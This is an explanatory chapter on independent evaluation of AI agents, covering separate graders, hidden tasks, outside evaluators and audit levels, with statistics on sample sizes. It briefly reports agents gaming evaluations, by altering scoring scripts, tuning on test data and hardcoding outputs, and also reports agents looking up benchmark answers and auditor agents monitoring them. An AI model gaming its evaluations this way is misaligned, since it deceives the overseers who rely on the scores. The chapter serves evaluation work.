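Developers who read their own agent's logs can miss a mistake that an outsider would notice. A company can use several kinds of outside check, each of which removes a different error: having a separate program or model grade the agent, testing it on tasks its engineers have never seen, letting another organisation run the test, or opening its records to an evaluator it has no power over.

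| What is independent | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The grader, from the agent | The agent misreports its result or tampers with the measurement | The grader may measure the wrong thing |
| The tasks, from the developers' tuning | The agent does well only on tasks its developers practised on | Developers can practise on similar tasks, and few people can check hidden ones for faults |
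| The people who run the test, from the developers | The developers publish their best run or choose flattering settings | The benchmark may be faulty, and outsiders may set the agent up badly |
| The evaluator's money and access, from the company | The evaluator softens its findings or sees only what the company chooses to show | An honest evaluator can still be wrong |

Many evaluations have only one or two of these. Even the independent testing that AgentStripes requires for its highest level could use public tasks or a weak grader.

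### A grader out of the agent's reach

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, studied whether coding agents can improve on the best published machine-learning models in fields such as chemistry and ecology. In a pilot, they gave an agent a paper with its code and data and asked it to raise the reported score. On 5 of the 12 tasks, the agent seriously gamed the evaluation. Its methods included reporting results for a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose its settings, altering the evaluation script and writing the final outputs directly into the program. Zhong and colleagues point out that this need not involve bad intent. Research code often lacks a clear metric or a fixed division of the data, so the agent has to make these choices itself and can make them in its own favour.

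They then built AGENT4SCI, a set of 25 tasks from 20 scientific benchmarks, in which three agents have separate jobs. The first tries to improve the model but can see only the training and validation data. It submits its code, trained model and logs. The second runs the trained model on the hidden test data with a standard evaluation program. The third reads the first agent's trajectory and files, looking for the kinds of gaming seen in the pilot and any other misconduct. Before the agents ran, people had to reproduce each paper's published result using its code, and two reviewers checked every task.

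Four agents took part, each with eight H200 graphics processors and 12 hours per run. At least one of them beat the best published result on every benchmark. The average improvement ranged from 4.4% for Codex with GPT-5.4 to 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The auditing agent flagged no runs.

Hiding the test data probably did more to produce that clean record than the auditor did. An agent can't tune its model to data it never sees, and it gains nothing by altering an evaluation script if another agent computes the score. The auditor therefore had little to find, so the absence of flags doesn't show that it is good at detecting cheating. The pilot is better evidence, because auditors from three companies' model families flagged every known case of cheating in it, but this doesn't show whether they would catch cases nobody had already discovered. The sample may also be too small. If each agent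 attempted each task once, there were 100 runs, and even a perfect auditor could find no gaming in that many if the true rate were 2% or 3%.

A separate grader can confirm that a gain is real without explaining where it came from. The largest gain, 64.4% on a task about power grids, came partly from training the model on a version of the evaluation metric. This is a normal technique and the auditor allowed it, though stricter rules might have prohibited it. Zhong and colleagues had to read the trajectories to learn that nearly all the gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting learning rates, and hardly any from scientific insight. The agents also had eight processors, while each published model trains on one, so extra computing power may account for part of the improvement.

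The study's researchers are much less independent. They belong to Anthropic or its fellows programme, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was both the best performer and the usual auditor. To check for favouritism, they had three other agents re-audit half of each agent's runs, and the verdicts and scores agreed. This check addresses whether one model was lenient towards another, but Anthropic's researchers still chose the tasks, the time limit and the rules. They advise against treating the averages as a ranking.

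Separating the grader from the refund agent takes little work. The program that checks the payment records should use its own account, which the agent can't access.

### Tasks the developers have not seen

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small computer games that come without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, publishes some of the games for anyone to practise on and withholds others. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set.

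An unverified result from July 2026 shows why the hidden games matter. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens. With two Claude models, Schema scored 99% on the public games, which anyone can play as often as they like while adjusting a harness. The team disclosed that it ran the second model on every game where the first had scored below 80 and kept the higher score for each, which can only raise the result. Schema may be as good as it looks, but we can't tell from its public score whether it is a good general method or one that fits 25 familiar games.

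The semi-private set is not fully secure either, because ARC Prize has to send the games to the companies' servers to test their models. It requires the companies not to keep the data, acknowledges that some may leak over time, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also compares scores on public and hidden games. The public games are harder, so a model should do better on the hidden ones, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. Familiarity with the public games or chance could explain this. When ARC Prize verifies outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets, so this check would rarely catch a problem at scores this low.

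Secrecy also makes faults in the tasks harder to find. Outsiders found the wrong reference answers in τ-bench because they could read the tasks. If a hidden game has a fault, only the people who wrote it and a few trusted parties can find it. A shop that hides its held-out refund tasks from the engineers who tune the agent should therefore have somebody else who knows the refund policy check them.

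### Nine models on one evaluation harness

Developers who run their own tests can choose which result to publish. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Not every change favoured OpenAI. The company told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, harness and run.

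Variation of that size can make a reported score misleading even when no one fabricates results. If a model's score has a standard deviation of two points between runs, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above its true average. An outside evaluator has less reason to report only the best run.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran such outside tests on a large scale to compare nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Only two of the benchmarks already had results for four or more of these models in the same harness, so most differences in the existing scores could have come from either the model or the software around it.

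They built a single evaluation harness for all nine. To take part, an agent needs only one function that accepts a task and returns a response. The harness starts the agent in an environment separate from the benchmark's software, records every model call and its cost, and then applies the benchmark's own scoring. The team ran hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the evaluation time from weeks to hours. The 21,730 trials cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

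Telling a model to reason harder lowered its accuracy in most of the comparisons. A much cheaper model was also sometimes nearly as accurate. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27%, while GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the price. Developers who publish only accuracy omit this difference in price.

The team also used language models to help read the logs of four benchmarks. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, instead of solving the task. Others booked flights with the wrong credit card. In AssistantBench, an instruction not to guess sometimes led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold a right answer it had found because it wasn't sure.

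The team also found one of its own mistakes in the logs. A harness it had used for τ-bench's airline tasks had a data leak that made the results invalid. The team had already paid for the runs by then, and it dropped that harness from the analysis. Other problems came from outside the team. Some companies replaced the model behind a name without telling anyone, and some resellers served compressed versions of a model by default. A change to OpenAI's interface broke several harnesses.

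Outside tests are prone to underestimating an agent. A developer would probably notice an unexpectedly low score because it knows roughly what its agent should achieve, but an outside evaluator may simply report the score. For instance, most of the shortfall in Claude Opus 4.5's first CORE-Bench score came from the evaluators' harness. Developers' own tests are prone to the opposite error, overestimating the agent. Letting the developer check the set-up before the test, but not choose among the results afterwards, would reduce both errors.

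According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the leaderboard has since grown to 29,923 trials with 54 models and 13 harnesses, but only nine of the models appear on every benchmark. Trials are expensive, so many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are missing. If one model has run only in a good harness and another only in a poor one, their scores don't show which model is better, even though the same outside team ran both.

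### One model, 100% and 70.3%

ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward between moves. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's own memory features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The score compares the number of actions the agent needed with a human baseline, and 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

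In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize verified both results.

OpenAI had argued against the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). After each move, the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work the game out again. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the conversation instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its own products use them.

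ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, replies that one harness measures how models compare under the same conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both.

ARC Prize ran the tests, so readers needn't worry that OpenAI picked its best attempt. The gap between the harnesses is also very unlikely to be due to chance, because the earlier model scored 36 to 81 points higher with the adapter at all six levels of reasoning effort tested. That model scored higher with the adapter and reasoning switched off (96.7%) than with the standard harness at maximum effort (62.7%).

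Verification didn't settle which company's model is best. Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard harness with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* puts Astra ahead, at 100% against 97.72%. That table lists one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model, and the figures don't all come from the same harness. GPT-5.6's 7.78% is from the standard harness, while GPT-6's 99.95% is from the adapter. TNW admits it compared those two numbers in its launch coverage without mentioning the difference. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

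ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so it is also unclear how much each score would change if it repeated the test. Scores also depend on the harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. No harness is neutral, because even the minimal one involves a decision about what the model may remember.

A shop choosing a model for its refund agent should therefore pay most attention to tests in a harness like the one it will use. The adapted score is more relevant if the shop plans to use the developer's memory features, while the standard score is more relevant if it is writing a simple harness that several companies' models can share. Neither score measures how well a model handles refunds, and ARC Prize cautions that games with fixed rules and goals don't represent the complexity of the real world.

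### Who pays the evaluator

AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors, and some also give it free use of their models. To protect its results, ARC Prize publishes its donors' names and bars donors from seeing the hidden games or delaying a result. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three academics review the methods but not every result.

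These rules block direct interference, but they can't remove ARC Prize's dependence on a company's cooperation to test a model before release. ARC Prize also decides for itself which models to test. Because the rules are public, though, outsiders can notice departures from them. For example, the policy limits the cost of each run on the semi-private games to $10,000, but the 12 results for GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. There may be a good explanation, and the extra spending doesn't suggest favouritism.

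Government institutes don't depend on payment from the companies they test, but they can still lack access. UK AISI, for example, didn't have access to some models' reasoning. Evaluators therefore need funding that doesn't depend on their findings and enough access to test the models properly.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state how much access an auditor had and how far readers can trust the conclusion. It covers companies whose AI is at most a year behind the most advanced. An audit here means that outside experts use non-public information to check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards.

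At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all companies in the group. They describe it as the peak of practice in January 2026, so most outside assessments at that time fell short of it. Most relied on public information and products. Companies that shared more did so under individual contracts, and could influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published.

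AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At this level, auditors have access to more non-public information, which can include training methods, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They also depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company.

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take still less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is technically or organisationally possible yet, and Brundage and colleagues recommend research and trial audits to make them possible.

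At any level, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because the AI system has changed. The proposal therefore combines occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with new reviews after major releases or incidents and automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest. Each finding would state the assumptions it depends on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

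Brundage and colleagues base the levels on current practice in AI and on lessons from other industries. The levels describe how much an auditor has checked and don't measure the probability that the conclusion is right. Several people behind the proposal also work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, but companies and regulators should want evidence from trial audits that audits at the higher levels find problems that those at the lower levels miss.

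Much of this doesn't apply to a single pipeline. A shop has no training process to inspect, and it usually rents its model from another company, so it can't show an auditor the model's internals. But an audit of a pipeline can still state how much the auditor took on trust. An auditor who tests the refund agent only through the chat window, using the shop's description of its rules, has to trust the shop about almost everything. An auditor who takes the code, prompts, logs and payment records directly from the shop's systems, and interviews the staff who handle complaints, can reach a much firmer conclusion.

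The warning against judging an organisation by one component also applies to agent pipelines. The refund agent could pass every test while a former employee still has the password to the payment system, or while nobody reads the cases the agent refers to staff. An audit should also cover who can change the prompt and what happens after the agent hands over a customer.

Expiry dates are probably the easiest part to adopt. The shop could treat an audit as expired whenever it changes the model, prompt, tools or refund policy. To detect unannounced changes by the model's provider, it could run a fixed set of requests every day, like the one Hasan and colleagues propose.

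### Objections and replies

Outside evaluation takes money and time. One ARC-AGI-3 result for GPT-6 Astra cost at least $17,332, and before Kapoor and colleagues built their evaluation harness, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week. The usual response is to share the work. The harness is open source, and one published result can serve everyone considering the same model. At Kapoor and colleagues' average price per trial, running 50 tasks five times would cost about $460.

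Sharing an outside evaluation works less well for a private agent, because nobody else needs to know whether one shop's refund agent follows that shop's policy. An outsider would have to learn the policy, write tasks and read logs, and that work would probably cost far more than the trials. The shop could reserve outside evaluation for its highest-stakes decisions, such as whether to let the agent make payments without approval for the first time.

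Companies also have good reasons to keep some information secret, because an auditor's notes could help a competitor copy a model or an attacker break into it. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already open their records to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read it on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise it for them. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a shortened one. Readers of the shortened report have to trust the auditor's judgement about what to leave out, which makes the auditor's independence more important.

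An auditor's independence is in doubt if the audited company pays, because an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and companies can look for lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

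Brundage and colleagues recommend using insurance and government purchasing to increase demand for audits. Both might also improve the incentives. An insurer that relies on a flattering audit will have to pay for the accidents, so it has a reason to prefer a strict auditor. This works only if the insurer covers the relevant risks, and they want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies.

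The hardest objection to answer is that independent evaluators often use the same benchmarks. The airline tasks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard come from τ-bench, and Kirgis and colleagues judged half of them faulty. Ten laboratories could run those tasks honestly and agree on a wrong score, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Using many benchmarks limits the effect of one faulty set, unless they all bias scores in the same direction, for example by rejecting unusual but correct solutions.

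Auditors can partly address this by choosing their own measures and criteria, as Brundage and colleagues want, instead of just confirming the ones a company has selected. For the refund agent, an outsider could write new tasks from the policy without first looking at the shop's tests. If the shop had misread the policy, the two sets of tasks would conflict.

Comparing two separate audits can also give a rough estimate of how many faulty tasks both missed. Amazon's team had flagged 24 of the airline tasks, including 20 of the 25 on Kirgis and colleagues' list, or 80%. If it flagged 80% of all the faulty tasks, there were 30 in total, and the two teams together found 29. The true number could well be higher, because both teams are likely to notice obvious faults and overlook subtle ones, or lower, because some of the flagged tasks may have been sound. A shop can make the same estimate by having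 two people review its refund tasks without consulting each other.

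## Case reports: what it takes to move a pipeline to fuller evaluation

An outside evaluator can re-run only existing tests, which someone inside the company usually has to build. Most of the evidence about that work comes from teams' own papers, talks and blog posts. These accounts have no control group, such as a similar team that kept its old tests, so they can't establish that better testing made an agent better. Many come from companies with a commercial interest, such as Anthropic, which sells models, and Amazon, which sells services for running agents. Teams are also unlikely to give talks about tests that nobody used. The accounts are more useful for learning in what order teams worked, how long it took and what went wrong.

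Many teams start with very little evaluation in place. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products in December 2025 and January 2026. Seventeen had little confidence that an update had made their product better. At 19, developers tested the product as a side task, and only three companies had a structured test set with automated grading. All the companies had links to a startup accelerator, so larger firms may do better.

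### From real failures to a test suite

Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. A small suite can detect the effects of early changes to an agent because those effects tend to be large. Developers can draw the tasks from the checks they already make by hand, the bug tracker and the support queue, beginning with the failures that affect users most. *Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes the same practice at Zapier, whose customers build their own agents.

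Each task should be clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also needs a reference solution that passes every grader, such as the automatic solver Zhu and colleagues recommend. For the broken blender, this could be a script that makes the right tool calls.

The suite should include cases where the agent should not act. Anthropic learned this while testing web search in Claude. A model that searches for everything can score well on a suite made up only of questions that need a search, so the team added questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes.

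The agent under test should work the same way as the one customers use, and every trial should start from a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Anthropic prefers to grade with code where possible and with model judges where code is too rigid, with people checking the judges. It gives each judge a single quality to assess and lets the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information.

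Once an agent passes nearly every task, the suite can no longer measure improvement, but it can still detect a decline. Anthropic moves such tasks into a regression suite and writes harder ones to replace them. A dedicated team there maintains the shared software, while product staff and domain experts write most of the tasks.

The guide also describes two customers. Descript, which makes a video editor, tests whether its agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked, and does it well. It moved from manual grading to model judges, using criteria set by the product team and periodic checks by people. It now runs one suite for quality and another for regressions. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, started testing only after the agent was widely used. Within three months it had a system that runs the agent, analyses the code the agent writes, uses other agents to test the apps in a browser,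 and uses model judges to check whether the agent followed instructions. Anthropic gives no scores for either company, so it is unclear how much their products improved.

### Criteria that nobody could use

*Case Study* (Husain, 2026) reports two mistakes at Nova Escola, a Brazilian education nonprofit that used evaluations to improve a lesson planner. The team wrote its rubric before studying the planner's failures, and then spent time labelling data for problems that rarely occurred. It also built an evaluation for a fault that a prompt change was enough to fix. Its two annotators agreed less often than chance would predict, so the team rewrote the rubric with teaching experts and labelled the data again.

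Anthropic, by contrast, recommends writing some tests before the agent can pass them. Each approach suits different criteria. The refund shop already knows that the agent must verify identity, so it can write that test on the first day. It doesn't yet know what the agent will get wrong in its explanations, so it should read some conversations before writing a rubric for them.

Lyft's customer-support team had scores that nobody trusted. *Build Evals That Actually Matter* (Ung and Sharma, 2026) reports that the team's first judges used ready-made measures such as helpfulness, and an engineer who saw a helpfulness score of 0.5 had no idea what to fix. The team replaced these measures with pass-or-fail outcomes. For example, when a customer needs a policy explained, the agent fails if it hands the case to a person too soon or keeps explaining when it should hand the case over.

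Anthropic recommends partial credit, which seems to contradict this, but the score in its example shows which step failed, so an engineer can act on it. The example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, then fails to issue the refund.

Ung and Sharma add that a score should affect a decision, such as whether to release a new version, and that someone must be responsible for acting on the score. At the time of their talk, Lyft's simulator still relied on scripts scattered across several places, and the team was building something more repeatable.

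### A month with each company

Evaluation tasks are harder to write when the team doesn't yet know exactly what the agent should do. Lu and colleagues spent about a month with each of seven companies, meeting at least weekly, to turn the companies' work into 94 tasks. The tasks include screening job applicants, choosing electronic components and scheduling visits in clinical trials.

The companies' first descriptions of their tasks often left out most of the difficulty. One firm that handles clinical data said it needed to convert Word documents into a structured format. Meetings revealed that the agent also had to work out the phases of a trial, find the rules that trigger each visit, match them to fields on a form and check the constraints. Each company's tasks went through three or four rounds of revision, and several companies raised their standards as agents improved.

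When a task had no reference answer, Lu and colleagues looked for one in real business decisions. For example, the right answer to a résumé-screening task is the list of applicants the employer actually shortlisted. This keeps the task realistic but treats the employer's choices as correct. No agent averaged more than 39 out of 100 on the hiring tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 64.4 out of 100, when run in Claude Code. It scored 61.9 in Cursor and 53.5 in Codex. Lu and colleagues ran the top-scoring combination three times and report a 95% interval of ±1.8 points, but 1.8 is one standard deviation. The usual calculation of a 95% interval for three runs gives about ±4.5. Claude Code's lead over Cursor could therefore be chance, though its lead over Codex is probably real. Opus 4.6 was also the model judge, and its scores agreed more closely with those of the more lenient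 of two experts (kappa 0.78) than with those of the stricter one (0.70).

### Asking a coding agent to write the tests

Some of this work is programming, which coding agents do well. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) tested whether coding agents can build an evaluation for another agent. The researchers collected 20 agents and wrote two requests for each, one general and one specific. They counted an attempt as successful if the generated evaluation ran the first time and produced meaningful results.

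Zhou and colleagues compared four approaches with their own system, EvalAgent, which gives the coding agent written guidance on evaluation, reusable code and current software documentation. All five used Claude models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, EvalAgent succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts (65%). A coding agent that planned first but had no such guidance succeeded in 12. The paper's abstract contrasts EvalAgent's 65% with 17.5% for a single prompt, but a coding agent that saw only the source code reached 60%. They say that evaluations that ran on test stubs instead of the agent's real behaviour inflated this last figure.

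The generated evaluations were often shallower than their plans. One plan called for expert review on a five-point scale, but the code searched for keywords instead. Another evaluation scored travel itineraries by searching for 30 verbs, so "the museum was closed" got the same score as a detailed plan for a visit. Others ran without errors but gave every agent zero because they parsed the log format incorrectly. EvalAgent reduced these problems, but about a third of its evaluations still needed manual debugging. Nine of its 14 failures with Sonnet were caused by the same missing piece of code, which the evaluation library required.

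The success rate in this study does not measure whether the tests would catch a fault in the agent being tested. Neither does expert preference, although three experts preferred EvalAgent's evaluations to those of the agent that planned without guidance in 79.5% of comparisons. A shop could let a coding agent write the code that reads the logs, but choose the criteria itself and then run the tests on a deliberately broken refund agent to see whether they fail.

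### The refund agent, one step at a time

Suppose the shop starts with no automated tests. The table lists what it would have to add at each step.

| Step | What the shop builds | Who is needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Scripted model replies and stand-ins for the shop's systems | A programmer | Writing the tests and updating them with the code |
| End-state checks | A resettable copy of the database, a simulated customer and 50 tasks with reference results | A programmer and someone who knows the refund policy | Writing tasks and keeping the copy in line with the live shop |
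| Repeated trials | Software that runs many isolated trials at once | An engineer and someone who can plan sample sizes | Model usage |
| Path rules | Complete logs and rules in code | The person responsible for the policy | Agreeing on the rules and investigating false alarms |
| Model judge | A rubric and about 100 labelled conversations | Two people experienced in handling refunds | Labelling, and relabelling when the rubric changes |
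| Outside re-run | A package of tasks, code and logs that others can run | An evaluator with no stake in the score | The evaluator's time to learn the policy |

Unit tests catch faults in the software around the model. For example, if the payment service times out and the harness passes the model an empty result, the model might take it for a successful payment. A programmer can script that time-out and check that the model receives an error message. These tests run in seconds, but they can't reveal a bad prompt. The team in *Building an internal agent* had style checks, type checks and unit tests that worked well, but added an evaluation pipeline because none of them tested a whole workflow.

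End-state checks catch wrong changes to the shop's records. Suppose two customers named Novak each bought a blender, and one returns hers. The agent refunds the right customer but marks both orders as returned. A check of only her account would pass, so the evaluation harness has to compare the whole database with the reference result, ignoring only fields that should vary, such as transaction times. Perhaps 15 of the 50 tasks should end without a refund, and for those the test should also require the agent to look up the order and explain the refusal.

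The simulated customer has to be built as carefully as the database. In their talk, Ung and Sharma say that Lyft's agent passed more than 90% of its first offline tests, in which a model played a patient and polite customer. Scores fell when Lyft trained the simulator on real users' language, though the talk doesn't give the new pass rate.

Repeated trials catch occasional faults. If the agent pays twice in one out of ten runs of a particular task, a single trial has a 10% chance of revealing the fault, five trials have a 41% chance and 20 trials have an 88% chance. At the average price Kapoor and colleagues paid per trial, running all 50 tasks 20 times would cost about $1,840.

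Path rules catch cases where the agent refunds the right customer without checking their identity. The rule should require that, before any refund, the identity tool returned a match for the account that owns the order. Requiring only a call to the tool is not enough, because the agent could call it, get no match and issue the refund anyway. Once the logs are complete, a rule like this takes almost no compute to run on every trial and on live conversations.

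A model judge catches false statements to the customer even when the records are correct. For example, the agent might refund a blender properly and then tell the customer that she can't return the matching jug, although the policy allows it. Ung and Sharma suggest labelling about 100 conversations by hand. The team uses roughly 20 as examples in the judge's prompt, 40 to improve the prompt, and the last 40 for a final test. That test is small, so if eight of the 40 conversations contain a failure and the judge catches all eight, its true catch rate could still be as low as 63%.

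Model judges also need maintenance. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the drop came from the judge, not the product. Over six months, MagicSchool's judges reported 140,000 failures, and a second model could not confirm 94% of them.

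MagicSchool then chose a model for each judge, required repeated runs to agree before many of the judges could report a failure, and rewrote many rubrics to pass doubtful or minor cases. On a set of artificial test cases, the number of reported failures fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number that proved real rose from 24 to 43. Part of the drop comes from a narrower definition of failure. The judges still caught every case in a separate set of severe failures, but one judge had only 12 such cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate of 73.5%. MagicSchool could pass doubtful cases because a separate system handles urgent safety problems. A shop without such a system should send doubtful refunds to a person.

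The outside re-run catches mistakes built into the shop's own test set-up. For example, the shop's tests might load an old prompt that tells the agent to verify identity, even though someone has since removed that line from the live version. Every internal test would pass, but an evaluator who took the prompt from the live system would see the agent skip the check.

### How many tasks are enough

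If the agent passes 80% of 50 different tasks, the margin of error for a 95% interval is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points either way. The agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Ung and Sharma give the example of two scores, 84% and 88%, on 50 traces. The difference is two traces, far too few to show that one is better.

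Comparing two versions takes many more trials. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, uses a standard formula for the number needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials. For 80% and 85%, that is about 900 per version. With 50 per version, a team could detect a rise from 50% to about 76%, which is why Anthropic's 20 to 50 tasks can be enough early on but not for fine-tuning a mature agent.

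Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each task whenever possible, because tasks that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other. Suppose the new version passes and the old one fails on 8% of all tasks, and the reverse happens on 3%. The improvement is again five points, but about 340 shared tasks would be enough to detect it.

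Rare violations require a different calculation. If the true violation rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − r)^n. For 300 runs, this falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so an agent that never skipped an identity check in 300 runs might still skip one in every hundred conversations. When no violations are seen, the 95% upper limit on r is approximately 3/n.

All these calculations assume independent trials, but repeated trials of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. If the agent always passes 40 of the shop's tasks and always fails the other ten, running each task ten times produces 500 results, and the first formula would shrink the margin to 3.5 points. But the extra 450 results only repeat the first 50. The shop has still tested only 50 kinds of request, so the margin for new requests is still 11 points.

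Most suites fall between this extreme and full independence. With n tasks and m trials of each, the variance of the average score is

B/n + W/(nm),

where B is the variance between tasks in their true success rates, and W is the average variance between trials of the same task. More trials shrink only the second term. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the variance is split equally, so that B and W are both 0.08, ten trials of each of the 50 tasks reduce the margin from 11 points to about 8. Even unlimited trials wouldn't get it below 7.8. Running 500 different tasks once each would bring it down to 3.5.

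NIST's *New Report*, which summarises statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated trials can measure accuracy on the fixed set as precisely as the team likes, so the limit matters only if the team wants to know about the wider population. The shop does need to know this, because its customers will ask for things outside the 50 tasks.

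Treating repeated measurements as independent can change a study's conclusion. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) had three models review the same code changes. When the researchers treated all the pilot reviews as independent, code quality appeared to have a statistically significant effect (p = 0.044). When they accounted for multiple reviews of the same change, p rose to 0.19. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 468 pairs of trials per model on 36 tasks. The researchers had planned the study as if each pair were independent, but later recognised that the strength of their evidence depended on the number of tasks.

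Tasks can also depend on one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that standard errors are too small when a benchmark's problems come from only a few sources. If the shop writes all 50 tasks from complaints about one faulty blender, it will learn little about how the agent handles other products, such as shoes.

Adding independent cases can be expensive. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studied 27 separate sequences in which a model revised its own harness, enough to detect a change of about 6.7 points. Under the researchers' main assumption, unlimited repeat tests of each harness would lower that threshold only to 5.9 points. Detecting a change of about three points would take 126 sequences and cost about $85,000.

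### Choosing a level by the harm a wrong result would do

How much evidence the shop needs depends on the decision. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, averaging $40 each, and pays 0.5% of them twice. The duplicates cost $2,000 a month, which easily justifies a few days' work on end-state checks but not a $50,000 outside audit. The checks and the audit would only measure the loss, while a limit on total refunds per order, written into the payment tool, would prevent it for less money.

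A less rigorous evaluation is often enough when a person approves every payment, when the shop can reverse a mistake before it hurts anyone, or when a developer only wants to know which of two prompts to keep working on. For an agent that only drafts replies for staff, the shop can start with unit tests, a few dozen test tasks and regular reading of the drafts. If staff begin approving drafts without reading them, the shop needs stronger tests because staff review no longer catches the agent's mistakes.

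A team can also save money by running its full evaluation less often. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose 519 test questions take about three hours to run. They used earlier results to choose 200 questions across the range of difficulty. The score estimated from these questions was off by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.8 for 200 random questions. That is accurate enough to track daily progress. But She and Lin did not measure how often the smaller set would miss a harmful change, and they advise running all the questions periodically.

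The cheapest check can be the best one for a particular fault. In *GAUGE* (2026), a free check of whether the conversation reached its end ranked deliberately damaged agents more accurately than the full automatic evaluation did, because the damage mostly made conversations stop early. Detecting mistakes in meaning required a model judge at $0.60 per decision. A team could run the free check after every code change and save the judge for changes to the prompt or model.

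More thorough evaluation is justified when an agent's mistakes could cause harm that is serious, hard to reverse or hard for the person affected to detect. If the agent wrongly tells customers they have no right to a refund, many will believe it and never complain. The mistake won't show up in the payment records, so the shop needs experts to read conversations and check the judge. If the shop plans to let the agent refuse claims without human review, it has good reason to ask an outsider to test the refusals against the policy first.

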